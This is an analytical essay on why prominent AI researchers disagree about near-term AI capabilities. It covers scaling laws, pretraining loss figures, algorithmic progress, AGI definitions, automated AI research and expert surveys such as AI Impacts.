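# Why prominent AI researchers disagree about the near-term course of AI capabilities

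## What the researchers disagree about

Experienced artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree widely about what the next few years will bring. Some think today's kind of AI system will soon match humans at almost all mental work. Others think it never will, no matter how large the systems get. Some who expect AI to become enormously capable still doubt that businesses and households will change as fast as the labs make progress.

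One week in January 2026 gives a compact sample. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shared a stage in Davos, Switzerland, with Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind. Their host, the World Economic Forum, later published a transcript. Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks and had recently left Meta to found AMI Labs, spoke at a separate event in the town. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, compared the three. LeCun was more specific about timing in a lecture that April, which Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes. A grid of their positions looks like this:

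| | Can models of the present kind reach human level? | When will AI reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (January 2026) | Yes: models that write code and do AI research will speed up the making of better ones | Better than people at everything in perhaps one to two years, maybe a little longer |
| Hassabis (January 2026) | Not exactly as they are; perhaps one or two breakthroughs are missing | A 50% chance by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years" |
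| LeCun (January and April 2026) | No: training on text alone will never do it | At the very best, "on a good path" within five years |

A disagreement matrix is a table with people in the rows, questions in the columns and each person's dated position in the cells. Its usefulness depends on the wording in the cells. In Kahn's article, Amodei predicts that AI will replace the work of all software developers within a year and half of white-collar jobs within five. He is milder in the transcript, where he says models might do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do in six to twelve months. The jobs forecast he stood by there covers half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, over one to five years.

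A matrix shows where people differ. Explaining why requires finding a crux, which is a question they disagree on whose answer would change what at least one of them believes about the larger question. Suppose a couple disagree about whether to buy a house by a river. She opposes it because she expects the cellar to flood, and he expects it to stay dry. If records showing no floods for a century would change her mind about buying the house, flooding is a crux. They also disagree about the wallpaper, but that isn't a crux because settling it wouldn't change either person's mind about buying the house.

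On stage, Amodei said he thought his difference with Hassabis over timing comes down to how fast "you close the loop on coding". In this loop, a laboratory builds a model good at programming and AI research, uses it to build the next model faster, and then repeats the process with that model. Amodei granted that AI cannot speed up every part of this, since chips take time to manufacture and models take time to train, but he found it very hard to see the process taking more than a few years. Hassabis could see the loop working in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. In the natural sciences, checking an answer may require an experiment, and robotics adds hardware to the loop. He said it was unknown whether the loop could fully close, and suspected that closing it in some fields might itself require AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the full range of human cognitive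 abilities in one system).

Evidence that would bring Hassabis closer to Amodei's position might not change LeCun's mind. LeCun already accepts that language models can write code, so faster progress at coding gives him little reason to reconsider. But he denies that they can predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, and he argues that a machine cannot plan without that ability.

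### Three questions that come apart

The researchers disagree about whether present methods are enough for human-level AI or some idea is missing. They also disagree about when AI systems will do long pieces of work, and AI research in particular, without human help, and about how large the economic effects will be and how fast they will come. The people in the matrix do not divide consistently into optimists and sceptics across these questions, although public argument often treats them as a single question that separates the two camps.

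Hassabis doubts that present methods are enough for AGI, yet in May 2026 he said that AGI would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. For the five years or so after Davos, he expected a more ordinary change, with AI disrupting some jobs while new and perhaps better ones appear. LeCun flatly rejects today's models only as a route to human-level intelligence. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that they are useful and have a market. Amodei is the most bullish of the three about capability, but even he expects the effect on jobs to lag. He thinks AI will surpass people at everything before it displaces half of entry-level office workers, because replacing people takes time and labour markets adapt.

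The questions are still related. Hassabis said at Davos that if self-improvement is not enough on its own, researchers will also have to solve problems such as continual learning. On that view, the gaps in present methods would matter less if agents could do AI research alone, since the agents might fill them. The economic question is less closely related to the other two. Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology services firm Cognizant, told Kahn that most businesses had not yet restructured in the ways they needed to benefit from the AI already on sale. Such delays would hold back the effects of a better model too.

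### How a model is made, and what an agent is

Laboratories train current language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous quantity of text and other data from what came before, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the right piece slightly more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* as saying that better pretraining makes the later steps easier, because the model makes fewer mistakes while it learns from trial and error. When the trained model is used, it can reason before it answers by writing out working, in which it can try an approach,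 check it and start again. It can use more computation on harder questions, but its weights normally stay fixed. This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's work, which largely explains why models are strongest at tasks a computer can check, such as writing programs and proofs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the choice of a new research direction as an example of something a computer cannot easily judge. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that work without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.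 The word "scaling" can mislead here because it means improving models with more computation, data or model size, whether in pretraining or reinforcement learning. Someone who thinks that larger pretraining runs are losing their effect may still expect a great deal from more reinforcement learning.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A chatbot asked about a fault in a program will describe a repair, whereas an agent opens the file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Software around the model carries its commands to the tools and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of budget. Benjamin Larsen of the World Economic Forum also calls this "closing the loop", but he means a cycle within a single task, whereas Amodei means one that runs from one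 generation of models to the next. Long tasks are hard for agents partly because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, will complete a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the agent notices its own errors.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The Davos remarks are almost eleven months old, and the models have changed a good deal since. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tracks their progress by time horizon, the length of task (measured in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a given success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. In March 2025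 the horizon was about an hour. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859. The original proof was more than 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and that the proof passed all the main ones.

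Agents also do part of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. The figure was 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

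Models' judgement lags behind their other abilities. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents have reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks, yet they succeed less than half the time on much shorter jobs inside OpenAI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes company data of this kind as proof that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. The two figures are compatible because they describe different tasks, but a forecaster would reach quite different estimates from each of how soon an agent could run a research project.

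### The milestones people forecast

A forecast date means little unless the event is defined, and the most common one, AGI, has no agreed definition. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says AGI has already happened, by which he means an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He puts the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. Brockman, in the same R&D World article, considers himself 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, by which he means a system that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer.

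Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI can do at least the mental tasks an ordinary person can do, according to a podcast definition quoted in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence lies beyond that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Hassabis reserves the term AGI for something like Legg's full version, with physical skill added. His test cases, transcribed in Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, are producing a theory on the level of general relativity and founding an artistic genre, as Picasso did. The website Keep the Future Human sets a still higher standard, performance at or above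 top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, and acknowledges that no human would meet it. LeCun dislikes the term altogether. He says in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think it is general only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to understand.

Legg and other researchers tried to clarify this disagreement with a graded scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes rating AI systems by how well they perform, how general they are and how autonomously they work.

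When definitions differ this much, two people can agree on the facts and still give different dates. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Hassabis's "five to 10 years", counted from January 2026, gives 2031 to 2036. A headline could report 2028 for Legg and 2036 for Hassabis, even though the two colleagues' forecasts for full AGI are close.

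Some differences can't be explained this way, because people also change their minds. By May 2026 Hassabis was predicting 2030, give or take a year. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, said this contradicted the "five to 10 years" estimate. The change was smaller than that comparison implies, since in January Hassabis had also stood by a 50% chance by the end of the decade. His October estimate of two to three years is a larger change, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". The article also reports, however, that Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. Legg has also raised his estimate. In September he was still comfortable with 50% for minimal AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder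 warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, but by late November he was at 65%.

Some forecasters predict a narrower event than AGI. The AI Futures Project, whose leaders produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that can take over AI research from the best human researchers. Such a system would need neither robotics nor artistic talent, so it could arrive well before AGI in Hassabis's sense. OpenAI has set itself two related goals. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the first, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The second is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

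Automating all white-collar work is a broader milestone, and its meaning is ambiguous. It can mean that AI can do every task people now do at a desk, at a price and quality employers would accept, or that employers have handed those tasks over to AI. The second might happen years after the first, or never where the law requires a human signature. Amodei's forecast is about actual employment, and only in entry-level jobs, so it doesn't commit him to a date for either.

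## Public statements on whether present methods are enough

Outsiders know about this disagreement mostly from essays, lectures and podcasts by people who build or criticise AI systems. Those who think present methods are enough usually appeal to the scaling laws, but they often imply that these laws predict more than they do.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known version dates from 2020, when Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss of each. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. When the team chose the best model size for each amount of computation *C*, and had plenty of data, loss followed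 a power law:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. The loss falls dependably as computation increases, but each tenfold increase multiplies it by only 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computation.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe. Kaplan's team had advised putting most extra computation into bigger models, whereas Hoffmann's found that data should grow in step with model size. They fitted this formula:

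L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the second term, which depends on *N*, about 0.08 and the third, which depends on *D*, about 0.16. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would therefore improve by only 0.08. Reducing the third term requires more text, and the supply is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock was around 300 trillion tokens and that laboratories would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Later researchers revised Hoffmann's constants, and laboratories can stretch the supply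 by reusing text or generating more of it, but the basic problem remains.

Bradley, Biderman, Koyejo and co-authors (2024) examined why loss is predictable while particular skills are not, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Part of the reason is how the benchmarks are scored. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than a few specific wrong ones, so forecasters must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. Each step in converting loss to a test score weakens the statistical link between the two.

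In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says the scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" with more computing power, and links to the 2020 paper. That paper gives a law for loss, but not for cognitive capabilities. The evidence for the link between loss and capabilities is that, for more than a decade, models with lower loss have also turned out to be more capable. This is good evidence, but nobody has derived how much more capable the next reduction in loss will make models.

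### The case that present methods suffice

Amodei concluded in that June essay that if the laws hold for "a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls powerful AI, or a country of geniuses in a datacentre. In early 2025 he had named 2026 or 2027 as the likely date, so his estimate is now about a year later. His explanation of what drives progress changed more. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. He now wanted companies to slow down.

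Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". By the summer of 2026 he believed the singularity had arrived. The Week explains the singularity as the point where people can no longer keep up with AI improving itself. Altman has said much less than OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about why present methods should be enough.

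Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's intelligence and everything afterwards draws it out. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Abilities that nobody specified then appear. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 could reason productively by writing out its steps. OpenAI could then train this ability to reason. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that results in mid-2023 first convinced his team that it could scale up the training of reasoning models.

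Longer reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that must answer at once has to fit the whole solution into that computation. Writing a thousand tokens of reasoning first gives it roughly a thousand times as much, and reinforcement learning teaches it which reasoning leads to correct answers. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, said in 2025 that this kind of training had "finally worked" in language models. But he told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that the conclusive demonstrations were essentially in competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can supply the feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the institute's index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, an acceleration that came with reasoning models.

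### What the laboratories' loss figures show

Until November 2026 outsiders could not see whether pretraining was still improving. Pachocki then published the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models on part of the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model, which began to solve open mathematical problems, about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the later model gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be.

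Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

The slow years are as informative as the fast ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter is thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, almost three years older. People who thought pretraining had stalled were therefore broadly right about the models OpenAI was shipping in that period. They went wrong if they inferred that AI had stalled, because reinforcement learning and reasoning kept raising what the models could do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same point when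 he replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the values in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
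| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, so the 22-point difference between the first and third rows came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Scores similarly rose across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, though by less, from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Pretraining still matters. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering, but GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored ten points higher.

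The curve itself may be misleading for several reasons. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which could hide real progress in the years when the curve is flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. The choice of test also matters, because a laboratory that trains on more code will improve faster at predicting code than at predicting prose. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

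Figures from two other companies make a pure artefact less likely. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, describes a large drop in loss for the November model and a clear jump in capability over Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude then on sale.

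Pachocki and Amodei disagree about why progress sped up. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Amodei ranks AI's own contribution first across the industry. Each may be right about his own company. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a backlog of human research can run out, whereas AI's contribution should grow as the models improve.

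### Computation or better algorithms

In his December article, Kaplan complicates the theory he helped to found, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number. backslashN (2026) quotes a clarification from Anthropic in *backslashN's Shortform* and notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there adds that, because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the very strongest may have used more.

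Independent estimates also find fast algorithmic progress, though they disagree on the speed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They then used estimates of training computation to work out how much of the improvement in capability came from using more computation and how much from using it more efficiently. By Epoch AI's summary, the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

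MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reaches a much higher figure, 16 to 60 times a year, by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least computation. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor would look efficient by comparison. The higher figure may be a fair guide to how quickly a follower can reproduce a leader's results with less computation. Ho's figure is the better guide to progress at the frontier, but Kaplan's disclosure shows how it could be too low. If public estimates have overstated the computation behind recent models by more than they did for older ones, the true algorithmic rate is above sixfold a year.

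Computation still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. Some ideas also help only in large models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, made a huge difference, and that the advantage grew with scale. This makes it somewhat artificial to divide credit cleanly between algorithms and computation.

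The claim that scaling is enough has broadened since 2023, when it generally meant that bigger pretraining runs on more text would lead to human-level AI. By 2025 it also included reinforcement learning and more computation when a model is used. In the 2026 statements it also covers a steady supply of better algorithms, some of them produced by the models themselves. The broader claim is much easier to defend, because almost any invention that keeps the language model at the centre now counts as a success for present methods. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic has since done by other means refutes a sceptic who said in 2023 that larger pretraining runs would not be enough.

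### What the doubters think is missing

Hassabis is the closest to the optimists. He thought one or two breakthroughs might be missing, and continual learning is among the candidates. It would let a model keep learning from its work, as a new employee does over months. Updating a model's weights as it works to store something new tends to damage what those weights already encode, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers partly work around this by having agents keep notes and reread them, though notes preserve facts better than skills.

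Through 2025, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he was saying two to three. He may still believe that breakthroughs are missing but expect people or AI models to find them soon. Legg's forecast has moved less. In late 2025, he named continual learning and visual reasoning as weaknesses but saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing them. He also forecasts "minimal AGI", which doesn't require the scientific originality that Hassabis demands.

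Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, thinks present models fall short in how they learn. In late 2024 he compared text to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet and so the supply is finite, and predicted that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main argument was that models generalise far worse than people. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He said the second would probably have the better career, and that models resemble the first. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

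The later loss figures are mixed evidence for his view. Progress in pretraining sped up again within months of his interview, and he had given little reason to expect that. But OpenAI credits the improvement to years of research as well as computation, which is close to what he recommended. Lower loss also doesn't directly test his comparison with students, because a model could predict text very well and still need far more practice than a person to learn a new trade.

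Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. Advocates of scaling have long cited his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs a goal and has to learn what will happen when it acts, adjusting when the result surprises it. Training with checkable rewards partly addresses his objection, since the model does act and find out whether it succeeded. However, that learning stops when the laboratory releases the model, and Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning.

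LeCun thinks present systems lack a world model, a component that predicts what would happen if a given action were taken in the present situation. A machine with a world model can plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing a sequence that should meet its goal. In the designs LeCun favours, a network reduces the scene to an abstract description and predicts how that description will change. It doesn't predict every pixel, because most of that detail, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable. He has pursued this approach for years, and his opinion changed little when he left Meta to found AMI Labs.

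LeCun supports his view with a calculation he often repeats in lectures. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text, yet the child understands falling objects better than the model does. But one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and people blind from birth reason perfectly well, which weakens the comparison. LeCun replies that redundancy is what makes learning from video possible. He has also long argued that language models were doomed because errors compound with every token, but that argument looks weak now that agents routinely repair their own mistakes.

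Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not reliably apply rules outside the examples they learned from. For example, a network trained to multiply may do well on short numbers and fail on longer ones, while a pocket calculator, which follows explicit symbolic rules, does not. Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. In 2026, he replied to people announcing the singularity that it would not come this decade, if it came at all. He pointed to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. Those cases are evidence about whether AI is reliable enough for a job today, but much weaker evidence that symbolic methods would solve the problem.

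The improvement in agents at the end of 2025 is the hardest fact for this group to explain. Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that a common opinion that autumn was that AI could not do significant jobs without continual learning or some other major design change. Within two months, many programmers were handing whole projects to agents. Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. The models had become less likely to fail at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it. So that kind of work did not require continual learning. It may still be necessary for jobs whose requirements nobody has written down, but sceptics who argue this should say in advance which jobs they mean.

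### What the mathematical results show

The proofs of 2026 count heavily against one popular sceptical view, that language models only rearrange what people have written. Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to work from. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the enormous Lean version to 76,000 lines. Pachocki describes solutions to old questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks deep learning could see a similar rush of discoveries as early as 2027, since its history is full of simple insights that researchers missed for years. If he is right, the models could supply ideas that present methods lack, which would change the argument over whether those methods are enough.

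The named sceptics mostly hold more careful positions. Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics differs from learning about the empirical world, because its consequences follow by computation from its assumptions and a system looking for a proof has a goal. A proof could also refute little of what LeCun says, because proving a theorem doesn't require predicting what happens to a glass pushed off a table. Marcus argued in 2025 that models that call on code interpreters had vindicated his hybrid approach. He can fairly point out that a neural network whose proofs are checked by Lean, a rule-based symbolic system, is also a hybrid. But his reliability argument led people to expect much less from the neural network, which had to find the proof before Lean could check it.

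Sutskever's claim is the most open to challenge. Models have solved famous problems in different areas of mathematics, which looks like generalisation, and no amount of memorised technique had previously been enough. But reinforcement learning may instead have given them something like Sutskever's 10,000 hours in every branch of the subject. Pachocki says the breakthroughs began when OpenAI moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76, which favours generalisation. Mowshowitz accepts this account but questions the inference, because everything else about the models was improving too. Giving the same reinforcement learning to two base models with different losses would help to distinguish the explanations, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

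### How far to trust the speakers

Almost everyone in this debate stands to gain or lose money or reputation depending on the answer. Amodei and Altman need investors to pay for computation. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic called for restraint at an awkward time, as it prepared to sell shares. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns investors that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Those who doubt present methods have interests too. LeCun's company depends on world models being worth building, and a smaller laboratory such as Sutskever's gains if ideas matter more than the size of the datacentre. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they do mean that a chief executive's confidence in his own method adds little to the reasons he gives for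 it.

Public statements by AI company staff can rest on private information, and outsiders often cannot tell such statements from hype until much later, if ever. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and that "extremely significant improvements" would come in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The figures he released in November put GPT-5.5 at about the same loss as GPT-4.5, with a steep fall afterwards. He had been in a position to know about both the slow progress and the improvement to come, but his listeners had not, and the remark sounded like salesmanship. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the heavy redactions in METR's report on the company by saying that details of what drives its speed-up are commercially sensitive and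 could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

Disclosures that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. McCandlish made a similar admission about Anthropic's computation. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he supports lowering the threshold for regulation to 10^25 operations, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He also says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the disclosure was not entirely against the company's interests.

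Interviews add another problem because they favor short answers. "Dead end" is easier to quote than Sutton's distinction between imitating people and learning from consequences, and people repeat a date more often than the definition attached to it. Listeners then treat each new phrase as a change of mind. Sometimes they are right, as when the programmer Andrej Karpathy reversed himself on agents within two months. But Hassabis gave two different-sounding ranges in the same week of January without changing his view. Later readers can at least check a written argument that includes a number, such as Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70.

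## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

Surveys collect answers to the same question from hundreds or thousands of researchers who are less well known than the few dozen whose opinions appear in essays and interviews. The averages depend heavily on how the organisers word the question and on who replies, even though they look more authoritative than any one person's opinion.

### All tasks or all occupations

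In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 of the 18,459 people who received invitations responded (15%). The survey predates reasoning models, but people still cite its results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, still treated it as the latest large survey of experts.

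AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of two versions of its main question. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

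| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey | Respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 1,714 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 774 |

The researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but put the same odds for every occupation 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't limited to one sample.

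Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the answers about occupations and those about tasks, but there are several possible explanations in their questionnaire. People who got the occupations version first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the general question. The largest category of hard cases, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, which AI has since entered faster than most other fields. "Occupation" may also bring to mind everything a worker does, including physical work, while "task" suggests something done at a desk. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And some people may have pictured employers actually replacing their staff,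 despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was drafted by language models and checked by researchers, make the same mistake when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability.

A smaller change, to the format of the question, also shifted the forecasts by many years. AI Impacts asked half the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do all tasks. It asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent respondent's answers would fit the same probability curve in either format. But counting from 2023, the first group reached a 50% chance in 17 years (2040), and the second in 34 years (2057). Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gave them equal weight.

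The result also depends on how the answers are averaged. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047. That year is not the median expert's forecast, though people usually quote it that way.

Comparisons over time are safer because the wording stayed nearly the same. The forecast date for all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT appeared. But when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, went back in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016, their date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although transformers had been introduced in between.

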